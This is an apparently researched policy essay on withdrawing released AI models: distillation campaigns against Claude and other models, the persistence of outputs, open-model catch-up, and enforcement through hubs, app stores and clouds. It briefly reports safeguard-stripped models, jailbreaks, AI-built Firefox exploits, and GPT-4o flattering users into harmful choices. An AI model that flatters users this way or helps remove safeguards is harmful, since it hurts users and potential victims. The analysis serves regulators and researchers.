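Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing computer programs. It collects thousands of broken programs and sends them to the teacher model, often asking for the reasoning too, because the student can learn more from the steps than from the solution alone. It then throws away the bad answers, which is easy in programming because a computer can run the repaired code.

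The company then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one word at a time. When the student gives the teacher's next word a low probability, training adjusts the student's weights to raise it. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6 for a 1 percent chance and 0.1 for a 90 percent chance. After many corrections, the student gives answers like the teacher's to problems that neither has seen before.

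The teacher model can also grade the student model's own attempts, and further training then reinforces whatever scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Claude grade answers in this way.

A small project to train one model on another's answers needs few queries. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

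Companies that want a broad range of skills collect many more of a model's responses. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the traffic across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

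Collecting this much data need not take long. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which would take about 11 hours at one request a minute. A careful distiller would go more slowly, since such a burst would be easy to notice. But if a regulator took even a few weeks to withdraw a model, a patient distiller would still have enough time. Limiting the release to vetted partners would give distillers much less access to the model.

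### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

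China's foreign ministry replied the next day, urging the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears." It attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions.

The commerce ministry had answered earlier claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said the Americans had no evidence and were applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials sounded more flexible in private. At talks in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a U.S. official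 told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

The accusation is hard to dismiss entirely. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and that account data from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. But the agencies made at least one timing error. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

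People close to the matter also disagree about how much distillation contributed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' claim most relevant to withdrawal is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The commerce ministry treated such short intervals as evidence that Chinese developers had not copied. Such intervals would be too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but a developer can add distilled data near the end of training. Anthropic once saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude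 model within 24 hours of the model's release.

If the agencies are right, less than three weeks on the market was enough for some of Fable 5's ability to reach K3, another company's model that people can download. Suspending Fable 5 a second time would not affect K3, because K3 has different weights and a different developer. An American official would have to start over with that developer, which is in Beijing.

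Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Developers are getting better at spotting and blocking distillers, and the agencies advised them to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could well slow the training of new distilled models, but a model that has already been trained keeps what it learned, even if its developer can never query the original model again.

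### Answers already delivered

Users also keep what a model has produced for them. Much of this is harmless, such as letters, summaries and homework, and some is useful enough that nobody would want it recalled.

Code can remain in use for years after the model that wrote it is withdrawn. If a model regularly made the same security mistake, withdrawing it would prevent new cases but leave existing ones in place. Owners could fix them only if they knew which parts of their software the model had written. Car makers have an advantage here because they keep records of which parts went into which cars.

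A list of security flaws remains useful after the model that found them is withdrawn, but only until the flaws are repaired. Anthropic's partners used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If Anthropic had withdrawn that model the next day, the partners could still have repaired every flaw on their list. An attacker who had found the same flaws could still have exploited them until the software's owners installed the repairs.

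After a model is withdrawn, developers can still use synthetic datasets, which are collections of examples the model wrote, to train other models in its skills. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to Chinese developers because they could reuse the answer to one expensive query. Developers can train any number of later models on the 10,750 examples made from o1's answers, and the owner of those examples can share them as easily as any other file. Closing every fraudulent account would not let Anthropic recover any of the 16 million exchanges.

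A model's advice and pictures can continue to cause harm after the model is withdrawn. X's restrictions on Grok's image tool stopped new pictures of undressed women, but people could keep and repost the ones they had already saved. OpenAI's return to the previous version of GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking medicine because the model praised the idea.

The developer of a hosted model may still have logs of what the model told each account. After fixing a jailbreak, it could search them for other accounts that had used it, warn the owners of threatened software, or notify the police. This would be the closest equivalent to the recall letter a carmaker sends to owners. But Article 93 of the EU AI Act concerns the model itself, so a request to withdraw or recall it would not clearly cover a search of old conversations, and privacy law might limit such a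 search.

### How quickly competitors catch up

Withdrawing a model would delay access to its abilities for only a limited time, even if developers could prevent all copying. Developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and buy similar chips, so an ability that only one company has today is likely to be common soon.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how soon downloadable models reach the scores of closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights became public. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had matched that score 93 days before Kimi's weights were released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,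 scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days before Ergo's weights were released.

On November 4, 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5. On December 1, Amazon, whose researchers' jailbreak report had led to Fable 5's suspension, published Ergo, which scored close to Fable 5. So if Commerce had never lifted the June order, it would have kept Fable 5's general level of ability out of public hands for about five months, or perhaps longer if Chinese developers really did learn a good deal from the model.

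The Commerce Department was worried about hacking, though, and open models are further behind there. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and was as capable as closed models had been six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January at four months.

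Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The gap was similar for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company announced in spring 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind.

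The short gap also does not depend on the campaigns that the American agencies described. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in mid-2024, and the agencies date the campaigns from late that year. But his comparison covers only models the public could use. Developers often have stronger models in their laboratories, so these figures understate the gap behind the first laboratory to reach an ability.

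Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defenders because it expected similar models to spread, and the 10,000 flaws they found are a fair measure of what a head start of a few months can achieve. Withdrawing a model to gain similar time makes sense only if the model is ahead of all others and defenders can use the time. Against a biological danger, five months might be enough to stock some medicines or tighten checks on suppliers of dangerous materials, but it's a short time for developing a vaccine.

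How quickly open models catch up with the withdrawn model matters more than how quickly other hosted models do. If another company's hosted model became as dangerous a month after the withdrawal, the regulator could have it withdrawn too, but it couldn't recall an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### How much of the danger persists

Defenders of withdrawal can answer that this overstates the problem, because copies don't improve, large models need expensive computers to run, and a distilled model may lack the strongest abilities of the model it was trained to imitate.

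Copies of a withdrawn model become outdated. LLaMA alarmed two senators in 2023, but it is now so far behind free models that few people would use it. On Raschka's index, the best closed score rose to 368 by December 3, 45 points above Ergo's 323. An old model also becomes less useful for attacks as software owners fix the flaws it can find, unless its holder trains it further.

But an old model can be used on new material. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before they reach users' computers. The model worked out the flaws from these repairs and built attacks that worked during the delay. The researchers estimate that an attacker could use this method to read a person's files as soon as that person opened a web page. A copy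 of GLM-5.3 will have the same ability next year, and Mozilla will have published new repairs. Biological knowledge doesn't go out of date the way knowledge of particular software flaws does.

Kimi K3 is too large for home computers. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. But anyone can rent suitable machines by the hour, and the Firefox attack used about $1,000 worth of computing. That price might deter someone who only wants to cause trouble, though it would hardly deter a criminal group that expects to make a hundred times as much.

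The best evidence for the third reply comes from private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This fits Reuters' conclusion that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Developers may train on public questions or similar material, so public scores probably make open models look closer to the best than they are.

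Moonshot's claims deserve similar caution. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the company said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, which suggests it was level with closed models older than Fable 5.

A withdrawal can keep the strongest abilities scarce for a while, particularly if the developer acts before anyone has collected many of the model's answers. This helps most if the danger lies in being ahead, as with an army that wants better cyberweapons than its enemy's. It helps much less if the danger begins at a fixed level of skill, because an open model that is six months behind will still reach that level. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking in October, and Ament and colleagues used it to get into six recent releases of Firefox.

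## Model hubs, app stores and cloud providers as points of enforcement

If a developer is abroad, bankrupt or unwilling to cooperate, a regulator may be unable to reach it but can still act against the companies that give users access to the model. These include model hubs (websites where people share weights), app stores, and cloud companies that run models for customers. Car law already works partly this way. A dealer may not deliver a new car with an open recall, even though the dealer did not cause the fault.

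### Amazon as a distributor

The Consumer Product Safety Commission used a similar approach against Amazon. Outside sellers, many of them hard for an American agency to reach, had used Amazon's warehouses and delivery service to sell carbon monoxide detectors that did not work, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. In July 2024 the commission ruled unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 of these products and was therefore legally responsible for recalling them. The law exempts companies that only store and ship other people's goods. Amazon argued that this was all it did, but the commissioners found that it did more.

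CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies* announced the final order in January 2025. Amazon had to notify buyers of the hazardous products, refund anyone who proved they had destroyed or thrown theirs away, and report its progress every month for five years, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Labeled a Distributor, Amazon Given Hazardous Products Remediation Orders*. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) dates the start of the case to July 2021, so the CPSC needed three and a half years to get an order against a company that was easy to find. Amazon then sued to overturn the order.

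Unlike Amazon, which knows who bought each hair dryer, a model hub rarely knows who downloaded a model. But Hugging Face, the largest hub, lets uploaders require people to accept a license and share their contact details before downloading, and a regulator could ask it to impose the same requirements for risky models.

It is less clear whether a hub is legally a distributor. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, thought that the EU AI Act's definition might cover hubs, but that this would clash with the rules protecting websites from liability for what users upload. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company is generally not liable for illegal material unless it knows about it and fails to act quickly. American law protects hosts even more strongly.

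### Hugging Face and ModelScope

Hugging Face had no content policy in June 2022, when the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. He had used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to keep the model available with more warnings and without the one-click demonstration. The company later blocked it completely.

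Hugging Face now bans sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, code designed to break into computers, and anything illegal. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action," according to a copy of the policy on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, reporting a model opens a public discussion, so a complaint about a dangerous model may also publicize it.

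Hugging Face enforces these rules unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out the safeguards and labeled it "abliterated for offensive cyber." *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same uploader still offered another stripped version, which refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards. The company would not explain why it had removed only one of the models marketed for attacks. Its policy covers models "designed" for hacking, and an uploader can probably avoid that description by choosing a blander name.

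Hugging Face also runs Spaces, small apps that work in a web browser. Because Spaces run on Hugging Face's servers, the company can switch one off for everyone. In summer 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics asked the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site to make a woman topless, and seven did. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found that 73 percent of monitored requests were sexual, and 6.7 percent of those targeted a minor. Only 3 percent of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output.

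The report brought political pressure but no order. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for illegal online content. US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how it reviewed such tools before making them public, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Both officials were relying on Hugging Face to enforce its own rules.

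The European Commission directly supervises online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale judged in 2023 that Hugging Face was probably well below that threshold. Under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order websites to take down listings for products that pose a serious risk. This power covers AI systems, so an authority could use it more easily against a Hugging Face Space, which hosts a running app, than against a file of model weights.

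ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub, follows Chinese law, which requires websites to remove material that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social order. It does not seem to publish a log of removals, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it has removed or how quickly. An American or European regulator could ask ModelScope to remove a model but would have little power to force it to.

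### Civitai and the payment companies

Payment companies had much more influence over Civitai, a site for sharing image models, than public officials have had over Hugging Face. In spring 2025 Civitai banned content such as depictions of incest and self-harm and made images of real people harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the new rules to pressure from the payment companies.

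404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai had lost its card processor and that card payments would stop on May 23, after which users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships. Civitai then banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* noted that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. One of them was presumably the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that month. It requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it does not cover the models that make them.

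The payment companies needed no law for this, since a private company can generally choose its customers, and they had a large effect within weeks. In July Tensor.Art, where many Civitai users had gone, restricted similar models for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But users had already moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face, which has other sources of income.

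### DeepSeek in the app stores

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what its chatbot did with Italians' personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it.

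DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads there on February 15 on the privacy regulator's recommendation and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Existing users kept the app, and anyone could still open the website, so the regulator advised people not to enter personal information. The app returned to the stores on April 28, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

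On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop illegally sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or remove its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek had not complied 52 days later, so she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). Three other German state authorities joined the notice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google*.

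heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that the authorities would normally punish such a violation with a fine, and that blocking an app would be new. But a fine means little to a company with no office or money in the EU. Although JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) used the word "orders," Article 16 only obliges the stores to examine a notice promptly and decide for themselves. Neither Apple nor Google seems to have removed the app in the following weeks.

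All three authorities objected to where DeepSeek's chatbot sent people's data. A regulator worried about the model's abilities would have gained almost nothing by removing the app, because the company had also published the model's weights.

### Grok and the app stores

Apple and Google faced pressure again in January 2026, when Grok was editing photographs to undress the people in them. On January 9, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked both companies to remove the X and Grok apps until Elon Musk, who controls them, had dealt with the problem. Wyden's office set out their case in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.

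U.S. senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove the X and Grok apps, citing the stores' own terms and giving the companies until January 23 to reply (MacRumors, *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*, 2026). The senators had no power to order a removal, and the apps stayed. X restricted Grok's image tool within days, but it was also facing investigations and national blocks, so it is uncertain how much the letter contributed. Both services would have stayed available in a web browser even if the stores had removed the apps.

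Pressure on the stores continued in the spring, when Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter to Apple about "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The EU has since given regulators a firmer legal basis with an AI Act ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The same day, the European Commission sent questions under the Digital Services Act to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

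Hugging Face was not on that list. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, had argued in July that a ban aimed at apps would miss the tools further up the supply chain. The ban is worded broadly enough to cover a Hugging Face Space, but the obvious target would be its builder, who may be an anonymous user.

App stores could do more than they did in any of these cases. In 2011 Google remotely deleted malicious apps from Android phones, which was a true recall. A regulator that wanted the same for an AI app would have to persuade Google that the app was as harmful as malware.

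### Cloud providers

When a cloud company resells a hosted model, as Amazon does with Claude, it bills the customer, who may never deal with the developer. The cloud company can withdraw the model from its customers or close a customer's account.

Cloud providers' standard contracts make it fairly easy to suspend or drop a customer. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately on giving notice if the customer's activity endangers others' security or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon may also end the contract to comply with the law or with a government's request. A non-binding request from a regulator would therefore give Amazon a contractual ground to act, but would not oblige it to.

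Cloud companies have enforced such terms quickly. In January 2021 Amazon told the social network Parler on a Saturday that it would suspend Parler's account for failing to remove threats of violence, and Parler was offline by Monday morning. Parler found another host and returned about a month later. In September 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to certain storage and AI services, seven weeks after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere by then.

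A cloud company can offer an open-weight model to customers without involving its developer. In the week that DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 model to their clouds. This solved the privacy problem, since the data no longer went to DeepSeek, but it also shows that removing one app gives a regulator little control over a model.

Cloud companies have less control over customers who rent bare machines and install a model themselves, because the companies do not normally inspect what runs on those machines. Still, models as large as Kimi K3 do not fit on home computers as small models do, so most of their users have to rent a machine or buy access from a company that has one.

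### Open-source releases under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or have to disclose that they are AI or that their output is artificial. An open-source nudify tool is therefore banned like any other. The exemption affects whom a regulator can contact.

A separate exemption covers open-source general-purpose models. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a license that forbids commercial use is too restrictive.

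This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it matters most when a less capable model turns out to be dangerous. If the model's developer is outside the EU and has no representative there, the Commission may have nobody there to send a request to, and a hub or cloud company may be the only business it can reach.

The guidelines help a little when a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider, so the Commission can send its requests to that company.

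### Ways around a removal

People who want a model that a hub has removed can often get it from the developer's own website or from another hub. This would be a particular problem for American regulators dealing with Chinese models, which usually appear on the Chinese hub ModelScope as well as Hugging Face. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, have no central operator to contact. Mistral released its first model in 2023 as a BitTorrent link. Companies that have already copied a model to their own servers can keep running it without any intermediary.

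Removing an app from a store leaves the copies already on people's phones, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store. A government can order internet providers to block a website, but many people know how to get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

### Over-removal and private regulators

Intermediaries have a reason to remove too many models, because they usually lose little by removing a lawful one and may lose a great deal by keeping an illegal one. Hugging Face deleted two models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. It removed one of them after a request, citing a license that barred political uses. It at first concealed who had made the request and later said it was a rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials were behind the request. 404 Media's *Hugging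 Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that similar models of the American president stayed up.

The senators' letter about Grok also supports the worry, perhaps unintentionally. According to Notebookcheck, the senators pointed out that Apple and Google had removed ICEBlock and Red Dot, apps that shared information about immigration enforcement and contained nothing illegal. They meant that the stores could surely remove Grok too, but the removals also show that the stores will remove lawful apps under political pressure.

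Intermediaries have removed too few nudify tools and too few of the hacking models on Hugging Face. They seem to respond to the strongest pressure on them, which may have little to do with how dangerous the product is.

The Berlin notice prompted a related objection in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, which asked whether Apple and Google were ready to become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes when an app could be illegal in one EU country and legal in the next. Amazon had a hearing and could go to court before it had to recall anything, but Civitai had neither protection when its card processor dropped it.

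There are also very few of these companies. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Fortune's *It's official* (2026). Analysts quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* said the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key channel for distributing AI. Nvidia also publishes open models, so it would decide whether to remove its competitors' models. A law requiring published reasons and an appeal would reduce this problem, and the Digital Services Act already requires some of this in Europe.

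### Lawful users and casual users

Removal also inconveniences people with good reasons to use a model. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. Boudier (2026) wrote in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this did not work, and he advised other companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. When a hub deletes such a model, defenders who follow the rules will lose access, but a criminal gang can still get it from a file-sharing network or strip the safeguards from another model.

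However, many people who misuse AI are not determined criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards for themselves is different from a platform handing out models without them on a mass scale. The people asking Spaces for nude pictures used a free browser tool that required no skill. Many would probably give up if they had to find a 20-gigabyte file on a foreign website and install it.

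There is some evidence that companies can create friction by cutting off harmful sites and models. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, closed permanently after a provider it depended on withdrew its service. Its users could look elsewhere, but they lost the place where they had traded videos and advice. However, the models banned from Civitai soon reappeared on another host, so friction lasts only if the other large hubs refuse them too.

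Removing a model from hubs, app stores and cloud providers makes it harder to get. How much this reduces harm depends on how many people it takes to cause it. If nine in ten casual users give up on a nudify tool, far fewer people become victims. With a model that can attack a power grid, those who give up were probably never the danger, and a serious attacker will spend an afternoon searching for the file.

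## Can an after-the-fact power do the work of a veto?

A government that can test a model but not stop its release could argue that it needs no veto, because it can always withdraw the model later. That argument rests on four premises:

- Someone notices the danger in time.
- Someone has the authority and the will to act.
- The order reaches the copies that matter.
- The harm people suffer in the meantime is bearable or reversible.

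All four conditions have to hold for the same danger. If each held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time.

### Noticing the danger in time

A testing mandate helps most with detection. When testers find a danger before release, officials know about it on the first day, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. After release, officials would need to detect only the dangers that tests missed.

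The developer of a hosted model can look for problems in its logs and run new tests on the exact version people are using. OpenAI took one weekend to recognize GPT-4o's flattery, but flattery is easy to see. By contrast, GM cars with a faulty ignition switch stayed on the road for about a decade before GM recalled them.

Nobody has logs for all the copies of an open-weight model. Outsiders partly make up for this because they have the weights and can study the model more freely. But by the time they report a danger, people who want to exploit it have the weights too.

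### Authority and will

In the United States, the government's authority to remove a dangerous model comes from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the export law used to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law applies poorly to weights that a developer has already published. The European Commission's power covers models with published or unpublished weights, but it applies only to providers, some of which have no presence in Europe.

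The will to use such a power is harder to secure by law. After the June suspension, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington had shown it was willing to stop a leading model from spreading, but still had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger a decision, or how the public would know the decision was justified.

If officials face ambiguous test results and do nothing, the model stays off the market under a veto because nobody has cleared it, but stays available under an after-the-fact power because nobody has acted against it.

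A diligent regulator should leave some products on sale that it would have blocked before release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that learns how harmful an activity is only after it begins, when undoing it is costly. The regulator steps in only if the future harm exceeds the cost of undoing the activity. Suppose a hosted model will do $3 billion more harm than good over the rest of its life, but removing it would cost customers $5 billion in broken software and hurried replacements. The regulator should leave it on sale, even though it should have blocked the model if it had known this in advance.

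Companies can also deliberately make their actions harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval and then began integrating the two platforms, making a later breakup more expensive. An AI developer could similarly rush its model into hospital and bank software. It could also publish the weights, after which no order could undo the release. A law that gives officials strong powers to withdraw hosted models but no control over publishing weights might therefore push developers to publish them.

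### Reaching the copies that matter

For a hosted model, this premise mostly holds because the developer can switch the model off, although answers it has already given and models distilled from it remain. For an open-weight model, it holds only where discouraging casual users is enough, as with a nudify tool, and not when the threat is a serious attacker.

### Harm in the meantime

Whether the harm done before a model is withdrawn is tolerable depends more on the kind of danger than on how the developer released the model. People who lose money to a scam can, at least in principle, get it back from an insurer. But a user who gets working instructions for a pathogen from a hosted model keeps them even if the model is switched off the next day.

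One reply is that the developer can pay for the harm afterwards, and that expecting to pay will make it careful. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when that is true.

### Rules before harm and payment after it

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between regulation and lawsuits: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

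Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) models a company that spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A company motivated only by the threat of lawsuits instead minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets. It takes too little care whenever victims might not sue or the harm could exceed its assets.

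Suppose a model could do $1 trillion of harm, its developer has $100 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of tracing the harm and suing. The developer will then be only as careful as if the harm were $50 billion, a twentieth of the real figure.

A regulator can require more care as a condition of doing business. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how risky each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Shavell found that combining regulation with lawsuits is usually best, because the regulator can set a lower standard and rely on the fear of lawsuits to push riskier companies above it. If companies would pay for only a small fraction of the harm they cause, lawsuits add nothing and the regulator must rely on the standard alone. Catastrophic misuse of AI looks like that case, but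 ordinary harms such as defamation do not.

The threat of withdrawal has a similar limit as a deterrent. It can work even if no victim sues and the developer couldn't pay damages, but the developer stands to lose only the model's future earnings, however much harm the model could do.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that an efficient policy will, in certain important cases, restrict activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. If a choice is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, the chance to learn more is a reason to wait, even when waiting has drawbacks.

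Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple two-period model. A landowner who develops in the first period can't undo it in the second, while one who waits can decide after learning what the land is worth in each use. The value of keeping the choice open is the average value of the best choices made with that knowledge, minus the value of the best choice made without it. This difference is never negative.

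The same arithmetic applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80 percent chance of bringing 100 more and a 20 percent chance of doing 300 of damage. Publishing now is worth 10 + 80 − 60 = 30 on average. A developer that waits until it learns which case is true, and publishes only in the good one, can expect 80.

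If the developer learns nothing during the wait, waiting is worth only 20, less than publishing at once. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise argues that delaying a public project gains nothing if no new information can resolve the uncertainty. By this reasoning, a compulsory 21-day wait before release is valuable only if the testers learn something and someone can act on it.

Economists later disputed whether the result still holds when people choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that it usually does. Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, and the original result holds for such choices.

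Using a hosted model may reveal what tests could not, which can count in favor of releasing it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren showed that a regulator should block an activity beforehand only if its expected net benefit is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain threshold.

Suppose a model is equally likely to do 10 units of good in each of two periods or 14 units of harm in each, an average of −2 per period. If the regulator allows it, learns the truth after the first period and removes it in the bad case at a loss of k units, the expected result is −2 + 5 − k/2, which is positive when k is below 6. A hosted model whose removal causes a loss of 2 should therefore go on sale even though it looks slightly harmful on average, while a model whose removal causes a loss of 8 should not.

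If the bad case causes 40 units of harm per period, the expected value of the first period alone is −15. Later gains in the good case cannot make up for that, so the regulator should block the model even if it could later be removed without any loss. Hosting a model makes it easy to withdraw but does not justify releasing one whose first weeks could be disastrous.

### Approval and later withdrawal

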